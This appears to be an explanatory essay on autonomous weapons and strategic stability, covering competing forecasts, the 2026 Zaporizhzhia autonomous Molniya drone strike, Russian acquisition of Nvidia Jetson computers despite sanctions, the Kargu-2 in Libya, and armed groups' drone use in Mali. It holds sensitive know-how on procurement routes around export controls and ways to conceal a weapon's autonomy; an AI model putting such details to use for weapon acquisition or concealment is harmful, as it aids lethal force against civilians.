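# Autonomous weapons and strategic stability: proliferation, pre-emption and unintended escalation

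## Autonomous weapons and strategic stability

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Much of the public argument concerns the legal and ethical questions of whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and whom a court could hold responsible when it kills the wrong person.

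A different concern is that autonomous weapons could make war more likely. They might spread to groups that nobody can hold to account, or give governments stronger reasons to strike first. They might also set off fighting that nobody intended, including through machines reacting to each other. Strategists discuss these dangers in terms of strategic stability, an idea that Cold War theorists developed for nuclear missiles.

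### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most familiar definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. The definition depends on what the operator does, however sophisticated the machine is. A cheap flying bomb that attacks whatever its camera matches to a stored pattern is therefore an autonomous weapon, while a stealth fighter whose pilot picks the targets is not.

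The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes two related arrangements in the same directive. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the weapon and can stop an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, and the weapon engages only the targets that person has selected. Some guided missiles belong to the second category even though they steer themselves, because the crew chose the target before firing.

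There is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, lists several official terms that people routinely conflate and warns that confusing them could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum had ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

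Automatic defences are the hardest systems to distinguish from autonomous weapons. Armed forces have long had systems that automatically detect, track and fire at incoming missiles or mortar shells, because a crew would be too slow. Read literally, the American definition of autonomous weapons covers these systems whenever they operate without the crew intervening. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) excludes them because they stay in one place or ride on ships and trailers, shoot at objects, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. An autonomous weapon in Altmann and Sauer's sense would operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings and attack buildings, vehicles with people inside, or individuals. They admit that the difference is one of degree. A defensive system that automatically fires back at the source of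 a shell falls between the two categories and is no longer purely defensive.

Remotely piloted drones can be confused with autonomous weapons because they are uncrewed, which means only that nobody is on board. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimate that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Yet a single small attack drone there typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. Loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find a target and then destroy themselves by striking it, are also hard to classify, because the term covers both weapons that wait for a person to confirm the target and weapons that do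 not.

Even specialists use "autonomous" inconsistently. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that handles the whole mission by itself, but in the same paper they describe one Russian model as fully autonomous and say that Russia is fielding such systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if "autonomous" means two different things.

Decision-support software combines reports from many sensors and proposes targets, but a person orders the strike. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), therefore treats it separately from autonomy in weapons. Bondar and Mande think this separation is becoming outdated. They expect that the software that assigns targets to whole fleets of drones will soon do so without an operator, and they want the Pentagon to count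 that software as a weapon in its own right.

The separation may be weaker than it looks even while a person stays in charge. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, can turn an officer's approval of targets into a formality. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right.

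Autonomy is largely software, which blurs every one of these boundaries. Altmann and Sauer point out that the change from remote control to autonomy may come down to one checkbox on an operator's display, and that the two versions of a weapon can look identical from outside. Horowitz, who disagrees with them about a good deal, accepts that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. That makes a ban hard to verify, but it also causes problems when there is no treaty. A government watching its rival's drones cannot know which of them will wait for an order, and in a tense period it is likely to assume the worst. Outsiders who study an attack afterwards have much the same difficulty, because a photograph of an airframe can show an engine, a camera and a warhead but not who or what picked the target.

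### Stability and the ways to lose it

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals feel no pressure to start or escalate a war they do not want. War is still possible, but according to Horowitz it should happen only deliberately, because a government believes that a challenge to its core interests leaves it no other course. Many writers use the term more narrowly, for a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to launch a nuclear weapon first. The strategist Thomas Schelling, quoted in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), explained that the balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack a second-strike capability.

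In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress, divided strategic stability into two components, and Altmann and Sauer build their article on this distinction. Crisis stability is the absence, in a crisis, of strong reasons to attack quickly or first. Pressure to attack quickly matters as much as pressure to attack first, because a government in a hurry has no time to check its information. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to answer each of a rival's deployments with a larger one.

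Cold War missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, weakened strategic stability. One such missile could destroy several enemy missiles still on the ground, but if the enemy fired first, one incoming warhead could destroy all the warheads on board. Each side therefore had a reason for pre-emption, which means striking first in the expectation of being struck. Alternatively, it could launch on warning, in the 10 to 30 minutes before the enemy's warheads landed, and trust that the warning from its radars and satellites was correct.

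Multiple-warhead missiles also fed the arms race, since each side had to counter the other's extra warheads. Fear of a first strike pushed both powers to put missiles on nuclear submarines, which Altmann and Sauer give as an example of crisis instability driving the arms race. Washington and Moscow eventually limited missile defences and singled out multiple-warhead missiles for reductions. They also adopted confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and codes of conduct, which lower the risk of unwanted war without limiting arms. The hotline between the two capitals was set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

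When a conflict escalates, it matters a great deal whether anyone intended it to. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, as when a government losing a conventional war uses a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance. It is inadvertent when a state intends the act but misjudges its effect on the rival. For example, an air force might bomb a command post without realising that the post also controls nuclear missiles, leading the enemy to conclude that a disarming strike has begun. Accidental escalation follows from an error or an unauthorised act, as when a faulty air-defence battery shoots down a foreign aircraft that nobody ordered it to attack. In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two states against each other. Horowitz mentions the possibility that outsiders could deceive early-warning software. If one of them faked the signs of a launch, the victim might retaliate against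 an innocent neighbour.

In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues knew of no war that had begun by accident, although accidents had often raised tension between countries. But incidents involving autonomous weapons can be hard to classify as accidents or misjudgements. If a commander launches an autonomous weapon on purpose and the software works as designed, but it sinks a ship the commander would never have chosen, that could be either one, depending on what the commander should have foreseen. For the government that lost the ship, the more urgent question is whether to believe an apology. Horowitz notes that it is particularly hard for a state to signal that an event was an accident when the cause lies in software.

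### Why Altmann and Sauer expect instability

In 2017, Altmann and Sauer described autonomous weapons as "not yet operational", so their article is a forecast, based on Cold War history, trends in drone programmes and analogies with civilian software. They are also committed to a policy. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, and their article ends by calling for a legally binding ban on deploying and using the weapons.

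The argument begins with how easy autonomous weapons are to obtain. A nuclear programme needs ores, centrifuges and other exotic components that export controls can target. The parts of an autonomous weapon come mostly from civilian industry, where firms compete to make them cheaper. They give the example of laser sensors for self-driving cars, which had fallen from five-figure prices to a few hundred dollars. The most important component is software, which a rival can copy or steal. Leading states would hold themselves to high standards of reliability and legality, but they thought a crude version that did not meet those standards was already within reach of second- and third-tier states and perhaps of armed groups. The number of countries with armed drones had risen from two to ten between 2001 and 2016, and Hamas, Hizbullah and the Islamic State had used them too. If one leading power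 deployed autonomous weapons, others could easily follow and therefore probably would.

Competition then pushes people out of the decision. A remotely piloted aircraft loses time while signals travel to the operator and back and while the operator thinks, so a machine that avoids both delays has the advantage. In this account, neither side wants to give up control, but each does because the other might. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in March 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events move faster than human reactions. He added that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that Washington would then have to decide how to compete.

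Nobody can predict what autonomous weapons will do when they face each other. "Autonomous weapons and strategic stability" describes a severe crisis in which two swarms, groups of many uncrewed systems that coordinate with one another instead of being steered individually, operate close together. The software on each side has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack. It might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a sudden turn for an assault, and the other side's software would then react to its response. Rivals cannot rehearse such an encounter because neither will show the other its programs. The feared result is usually called a flash war, a hypothetical conflict that starts or escalates because machines react to each other faster than people can intervene.

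As evidence that such runaway interactions happen, Altmann and Sauer cite the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 and a 2011 case in which the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. The textbook is a weaker analogy than it seems, because the price took weeks to climb and the problem ended when one of the sellers noticed it. The difficulty was mainly a lack of monitoring, not speed. Their Cold War evidence is more relevant. American and Soviet early-warning systems repeatedly reported attacks that were not happening, and each time people had minutes or hours to check and held back. Software that reacts in a split second would remove the time for such checks.

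The last part of the argument is that cheap swarms reward whoever attacks first. Uncrewed attackers put no soldiers at risk, which makes it politically easier to use force, and they can be cheap enough to throw away. A swarm is also hard to stop because it can come from many directions at once. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated 103 small drones flying together and adjusting their formation as a group. Drones of that size carry a few hundred grams at most, but Altmann and Sauer think that is enough to kill a leader or damage a radar antenna. Even if an attacker had little hope of disarming a nuclear power this way, the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

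They qualify this part of their argument more than readers sometimes notice. They say that none of the three features is new and that states do not necessarily use a weapon more often because it is cheap, but the combination of features worries them. They also say that machine-driven escalation is a danger only in conflicts where both sides have such weapons, which excludes many of the wars in which drones have so far been most useful.

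The steps in this argument are not equally well supported. The claim about availability has held up well for uncrewed systems in general. Ukraine now uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, according to Bondar and Mande. Most of those still have remote pilots, however, and much of what Altmann and Sauer say about swarms and political risk applies to any cheap aircraft with nobody on board. They themselves write that existing remotely piloted systems had already made the use of force more likely. Only the claims about lost decision time and unpredictable interaction depend on autonomy as such, and in 2017 those claims had the least military evidence behind them.

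### The case for expecting caution

The main opposing view accepts most of the claims about the technology but doubts those about how states will behave. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that many of the warnings assume states will act against their own plain interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and a weapon with serious safety flaws does not. They test what they buy, and in the United States the fear that nobody can fully validate AI has slowed its adoption. Political leaders want to control escalation and dislike arrangements that limit their options. He also argues that the machines should be compared with the people they would replace, since tired, angry or badly trained people make lethal mistakes too, and some uses of software could reduce them.

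In their 2019 paper, Horowitz and colleagues likewise thought risk-averse bureaucracies were unlikely to lead the way in high-risk uses, except in states that fear for their second-strike capability. American rules give the general point some support. Under the Pentagon's directive, senior officials must approve a covered autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it reaches the forces, and a weapon whose behaviour changes through machine learning must be tested again. But the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need", which would be easy to claim in a crisis.

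This reasoning is most persuasive for nuclear weapons, which are Horowitz's main subject and which leaders have every reason to keep under their control. But *Risky Business*, a seminar summary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records him as seeing a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional military autonomy, because a country that fights at machine speed can also lose at machine speed. In his account, caution also changes over time. Users tend to trust a new technology too much at first, too little after it disappoints them, and about as much as it deserves only once they have experience with it. Automation bias is worst in the early period, so the pessimists could be right about the next few years but wrong about the longer run.

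In 2026, Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new doctrine says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is close to what Altmann and Sauer predicted and gives the pessimists some support. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible, since the doctrine describes a possible future and the official was describing the present, but the doctrine shows that planners think competition is pushing militaries towards full autonomy.

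In October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the Defense Department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to comply. It is evidence of thin oversight, but it does not document any weapon malfunctioning. Still, Horowitz's argument depends on organisations checking carefully before they delegate, and the department had filled only three of the ten positions in the office that manages training on its principles.

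### What to ask of a real case

Theory alone cannot settle either forecast. Testing them against an actual attack, crisis or accident, or against a simulation or an agreement, requires answering three questions about it.

1. How autonomous was the system? The answer should say who or what selected the target, whether a person could have stopped the attack, and how anyone knows. A drone that navigates by itself to coordinates a person entered is not an autonomous weapon.

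2. Which route does the case test: the spread of weapons to actors nobody can hold to account, stronger reasons to strike first, or unintended escalation? A militia with cheap drones is evidence about the spread of weapons and may reveal nothing about flash wars.

3. What would have happened with human-operated weapons? If a crewed aircraft or a remotely piloted drone would have produced the same crisis, then the cause lies in range, price or the absence of a crew, and a rule about autonomy would not have prevented it. If the outcome depended on a person having no time or no chance to intervene, the case bears directly on what Altmann and Sauer feared.

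## The Russian drones that chose their own targets in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a group of Russian attack drones flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the southern front. One exploded beside an apartment building and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later the New York Times reported that the drone had no pilot and that onboard software had picked its final target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, quoted in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

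The drone was a Molniya ("lightning"), a cheap fixed-wing aircraft of plywood and foam that crashes into its target and normally has a remote pilot. Almost everything known about this version comes from Ukrainian sources.

### What the operators set and what the software decided

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, describes the attack as Ukrainian officials understand it. Before launch, operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. Terrain images stored on board helped it stay on course. Near the station, software trained to recognise certain kinds of object chose one to hit, such as a propane tank. Nobody confirmed that choice, and the drone had no radio link through which anyone could have called off the attack.

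The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to a propane tank, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The immediate cause of the three deaths was therefore a flying error, not a bad choice of target. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, but one who had just lost it to jamming probably could not have. A direct hit on a propane tank at a petrol station could also easily have killed people.

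Whether the software "selected the target" depends on what counts as the target. People chose the petrol station, and the software chose an object there. The software was left with less to decide than the headlines suggested, and someone who regards the station as the target could call the drone a guided weapon with an advanced aiming system. The better argument for calling it autonomous is that its operators knew the place and the kinds of object it would look for, but not which object it would attack.

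The same technology allows much looser instructions. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister and writes as "Flash", says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that an operator can tell such a drone to fly in a certain direction until it sees the first warehouse. The operator would then choose only the direction and the category of target, and the software would choose the place as well.

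### How investigators inferred autonomy

The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio signals from any of them. The drones had cameras but no antennas to link them to an operator. Investigators found that they carried the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for robots and machine vision. Its memory was not encrypted, so the investigators could examine stored terrain images and code that, they said, showed which classes of object the software was meant to recognise and attack.

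Radio silence and missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drones by radio. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates would be just as silent, and so would one that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. Russia is already testing a fibre-optic Molniya, according to Beskrestnov in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Of the clues, only the code is direct evidence of who or what picked the target, and the public account of it comes only from Ukrainian experts.

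Outsiders have confirmed part of the hardware. Officials showed the New York Times two drones that had failed to explode, and its reporters photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia then confirmed from the pictures that these were Jetson Orins. This answers an objection in TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* that no independent laboratory had publicly identified the chip in a recovered Molniya. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article, although Ukrainian investigators say they examined it. That drone probably worked like the intact ones, but only a recording from it could show what its software did in the last seconds over Zaporizhzhia, because the code shows only what the software could do.

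It is also unclear how common these drones were. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) covers a post from three days before the attack, in which Beskrestnov wrote that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya en masse in the area. In an earlier post about a Molniya without a control antenna, he had described full autonomy as still in the near future. Other Ukrainian officials speak of tests that began in May. Local defenders are nonetheless acting on the claim. Tom's Hardware reports that they have put plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, which would be pointless against a drone that flies to a coordinate.

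### How earlier drones worked

The pilot of an ordinary Molniya watches the nose camera's picture through goggles and flies the drone into the target, according to Militarnyi's *Lightning 13*. In October 2025, however, Beskrestnov reported that intercepted footage showed Molniyas locking on to targets automatically, as Kohanets relays in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*.

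CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains what the lock does. The operator finds a target on the screen and marks it. Software then follows that patch of the image and corrects the drone's course during the final approach, even if jamming cuts the link. The software detects something that moves and stands out from the background, but cannot classify it as a tank or a tractor. There is still a human in the loop, because a person has looked at this particular target and decided to attack it. CSIS found that every mass-produced Molniya now has some version of this feature.

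In the Zaporizhzhia drones, a trained classifier chose the target instead of a person, which changes the likely mistakes. Tracking software can lose the object a person chose, whereas recognition software can choose the wrong object while nobody is watching.

In Ukraine, the main pressure to remove people from the decision has come from jamming, rather than from the race for speed that Altmann and Sauer expected. A drone that needs no radio link has no signal for the enemy to jam or detect. A fibre-optic cable has the same advantages and keeps the pilot, but CSIS notes that it adds weight and reduces payload and endurance. Russia's interest in both autonomy and cables suggests that its forces mainly want a drone that the enemy cannot jam, and they may have no particular wish to remove the pilot where a cable is practical.

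Even with a Jetson Orin computer added, a Molniya would cost a small fraction of the price of a Lancet, an older Russian loitering munition that CSIS prices at around $50,000. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, and Militarnyi puts the larger Molniya-2 at up to $1,600. The cheapest Jetson Orin sells for $249, so adding one would nearly double the price of the most basic airframe. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

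### The same computer in three other weapons

Ukrainian investigators have also found the Jetson Orin in the V2U loitering munition, an upgraded Shahed drone and a new cruise missile. The evidence that these weapons choose their own targets is much stronger for some than for others.

The evidence is strongest for the V2U, which Russia has used in combat since February 2025. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that it also had a mobile-phone connection, with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which a pilot could take over. CSIS says that the V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for this connection, while those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication. CSIS concludes from this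 and the drones' behaviour that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. It treats this as a decision the drones made as a group, without people. But the drones that Ukraine intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so a person may have been directing at least some of the seven. CSIS also writes that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". This is hard to reconcile with Bondar's description of the July 2026 deaths as the first documented case, unless the earlier victims were injured rather than killed or the evidence was weaker.

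The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia now builds itself. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), an entry in Ukrainian intelligence's public database of captured parts, lists an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in an upgraded model. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov called that model a "digital predator" that finds targets and picks the most valuable one. His claim looks premature. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes a wreck from the same month that had both the computer and a radio modem for manual control from up to 150 kilometres away. A year later, Beskrestnov still thought full automation of the Shahed was "only a matter of time", according to NV's *Russia adding AI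 to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026).

There is little evidence of autonomy in the S-71M Monochrome missile beyond the computer found inside it. Ukrainian intelligence announced the find in August 2026 and said only that the computer "may indicate" the use of AI, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). The same agency had earlier said it expected this version to search for and destroy targets without an operator, according to UNN's *Russia is developing not just the S-71 cruise missile*, but that describes what Russia wants to build. The agency also used the August statement to argue for tighter sanctions, so it has an interest in how alarming such finds appear. CSIS, which does not tend to play down Russian progress, warns that components alone do not confirm autonomy.

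### Why export controls did not stop it

The best-known American controls on AI chips cover the processors used in data centres. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted exports of the most advanced ones, with a particular focus on China, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Jamming can cut a drone's connection to a data centre, so the drone needs a small, light onboard computer that uses little power and can run software trained elsewhere. The Jetson Orin is built for that job and falls outside the data-centre rules.

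That does not make sales to Russia lawful. Russia faces separate restrictions that cover much less advanced electronics. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet Russia Sanctions* (2025) lists microelectronics among the priority items whose suppliers Washington was penalising, and in February 2025 the European Union also restricted controllers that guide drones. Nvidia says that its Jetsons are not available in Russia and that it will act against any customer who violates US export controls. It also says that many resellers sell second-hand ones and that it cannot track products once it has sold them. The rules are hard to enforce because a student can buy a Jetson for a few hundred dollars and resell it.

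Dates on the parts show that the supply has continued. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that Nvidia closed its Russian offices in 2022 and released the model in the S-71M a year later, so the computer cannot be old stock. The sources disagree about when it was made. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* gives March 2025, from the Ukrainian database, while HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* gives October 2025, based on the markings. Either date is about three years or more after the main sanctions began.

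China is the most important route. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through it. But Chinese companies made fewer than 9 percent of the 705 AI-related parts that CSIS counted in recovered Russian drones, while American companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. UNN's *Chessmen are being assembled* mentions a Russian firm that bought Nvidia products through an intermediary in Uzbekistan, though it does not say which products. According to CSIS, servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips also reached Russia from India, where such exports are legal. A pocket-sized computer will be even harder to stop than shipments of that size and price.

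### Ukraine's own autonomous strikes

Ukraine appears to have killed people with autonomous drones before Russia did. A Ukrainian manufacturer told New Scientist that in a test about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that two Russian soldiers died, but calls the mission a one-off and adds "if true".

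If the account is accurate, those quadcopters were less restricted than the Molniya, because their operators chose an area, apparently without even limiting the kind of target. The looser instruction may still have put fewer bystanders at risk, since an area at the front would have contained mostly soldiers, whereas Zaporizhzhia is full of civilians. The evidence is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia because it rests on a drone manufacturer's word. But a manufacturer is able to know which mode its product was in, and nobody with that knowledge has spoken about the Russian drones.

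Ukraine has since tested another system against fuel storage and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told the New York Times that it selects targets independently. Meduza notes that no deaths from those attacks have been reported. Fedorov's openness makes it somewhat harder to dismiss Ukrainian claims about Russia as propaganda, since Kyiv is admitting to the same practice.

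### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Before 2026, the usual candidate for the first autonomous attack was a strike in Libya's civil war. In spring 2020, the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel added that these weapons were "programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator.

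Many readers took more from that passage than it supports. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft made any particular attack. "Programmed to" describes what the weapon could do, and the Kargu-2 can also be flown manually. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* observed that the report does not establish whether the drone was operating autonomously or whether it killed anyone. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, refers only to "possible use".

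A press article's misreading of the UN report made the evidence look stronger. The article, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in its online casebook, says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drones. In the UN report, those words come directly after a sentence about Pantsir air-defence systems, and the passage then describes how the systems were being operated when they were hit. The losses seem to be mainly launchers, and the passage gives no number of dead.

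The panel had little reason to settle the question, because it was monitoring an arms embargo and the report lists Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya as a violation in itself. Turkey denied that the drones attacked autonomously. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish defence official Ismail Demir said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. But the panel was describing a campaign by Libyan forces with Turkish advisers, and the Turkish procedure does not show how a Libyan crew set its drones.

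In principle, a Kargu-2 steered by a person could leave the same wreckage as one that picked its own target. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had more to work with because some drones failed to explode, the missing antennas ruled out radio control, and the Russians had left the memory readable. The Russians may soon be more careful. Beskrestnov says that the autonomous Molniya that Ukraine shot down in early July carried a separate circuit to destroy it before anyone could examine it. A state that wanted to hide autonomous use could also leave an unused antenna on the aircraft, which complicates drafting the treaty that governments are discussing in Geneva.

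### What the case shows about spread

Altmann and Sauer's prediction about civilian parts now holds for drones that choose their own targets as well as piloted ones. Two states at war have built such drones in a few years. At least one of them used a computer sold to hobbyists, despite sanctions meant to keep it out of the country. Neither state had to match the leading AI companies. CSIS describes the Russian effort as adding narrow functions to cheap airframes that already worked.

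Buying the computer is easier than developing the software, though. Beskrestnov believes Russia has been using V2U flights to train its recognition software, and the Molniya began to receive similar equipment only after more than a year of V2U combat. A buyer of the same module would have neither the flights nor the engineers who learned from them. Captured drones could shorten that process. Ukraine says it has read the Russian code, so it can presumably study the code and perhaps reuse it, much as Altmann and Sauer feared when they wrote that rivals could copy software.

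Finished weapons are moving between states as well. In June 2026, the Russian state company Rostec showed an export variant of the Molniya in Minsk. *Russia Expands Molniya Drone Family With New Lightning 13 Variant* (Khomenko, 2026) describes it as a low-cost aircraft with four electric motors. Iran gave Russia the Shahed, Russia modified it, and CSIS cites reports from 2026 that Iran has used Russian-made Shaheds against the United Arab Emirates. It is not known whether the export Molniya or these Shaheds can choose targets.

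All of these suppliers and users are governments or government-backed forces. The drone attacks in Zaporizhzhia could all be attributed, and Ukrainian assessments even name the Russian brigade that is the probable main operator of the autonomous Molniya. The case is good evidence that middle-ranking military powers can obtain autonomous weapons cheaply, but it does not show whether armed groups in places such as Mali, Myanmar or Yemen could do the same.

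## Drones in the hands of armed groups in Mali, Myanmar and Yemen

Hundreds of armed groups have attacked with drones. A person steers nearly all of these drones, and there is no documented case of such a group using a weapon that picks its own targets. The best global count comes from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), which records political violence worldwide. Its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 469 non-state armed groups had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The groups include insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, and they operated drones in at least 17 countries in 2025.

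Counts of attacks are much less certain. ACLED records several strikes on one place on one day as a single event and files a strike during a ground battle under the battle, so its totals understate how often groups use drones. Counts can also differ widely between sources. In Colombia, ACLED recorded 149 drone attacks in 2025 and the defence ministry recorded 333, according to The Guardian. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups in the Middle East and North Africa. That is hard to reconcile with ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), which ranks Myanmar third in the world for drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia.

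### Commercial drones and foreign training in Mali

Two groups in Mali use drones against the army and its Russian allies. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) is a mainly Tuareg separatist movement in the north, and JNIM is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region. Their aims differ, but they have coordinated attacks. In April 2026 the FLA forced Russian troops out of the city of Kidal while JNIM killed Mali's defence minister near the capital.

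Their drones are small commercial models that cost a few hundred dollars. Security experts believe the groups get them from smugglers and then add explosives, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in Daily Sabah as *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics*. In its first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, JNIM dropped two bombs on a rival militia, but neither exploded. ACLED data in the same investigation show 81 JNIM drone attacks in 2025 and 96 more by October 2026. JNIM and the FLA together have carried out 235 since 2023, across four countries. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, gives a much lower figure for 2025, with nearly 60 drone attacks in all of Africa.

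Import rules have not stopped this trade. Nigeria tightly restricts civilian drones, but jihadists attacked a base there with several armed drones in January 2026, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) reports. Islamic State's West African branch gets supplies through Lagos, Kano and Dubai, according to an Institute for Security Studies study summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«داعش» في نيجيريا طوّر برنامجاً تكنولوجياً متقدماً*. Much of this network overlaps with legitimate trade, so it is hard for the Nigerian government to isolate.

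Armed groups also need pilots, and Ukrainians trained some of the FLA's. The group's spokesman, Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained FLA members in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. He had earlier said in AFP's *From Donbas To The Desert* (2025) that fighters who trained in Ukraine came back and taught others. An FLA source in AFP's *West Africa* said three or four Ukrainians also travelled to northern Mali in 2023 to give lessons.

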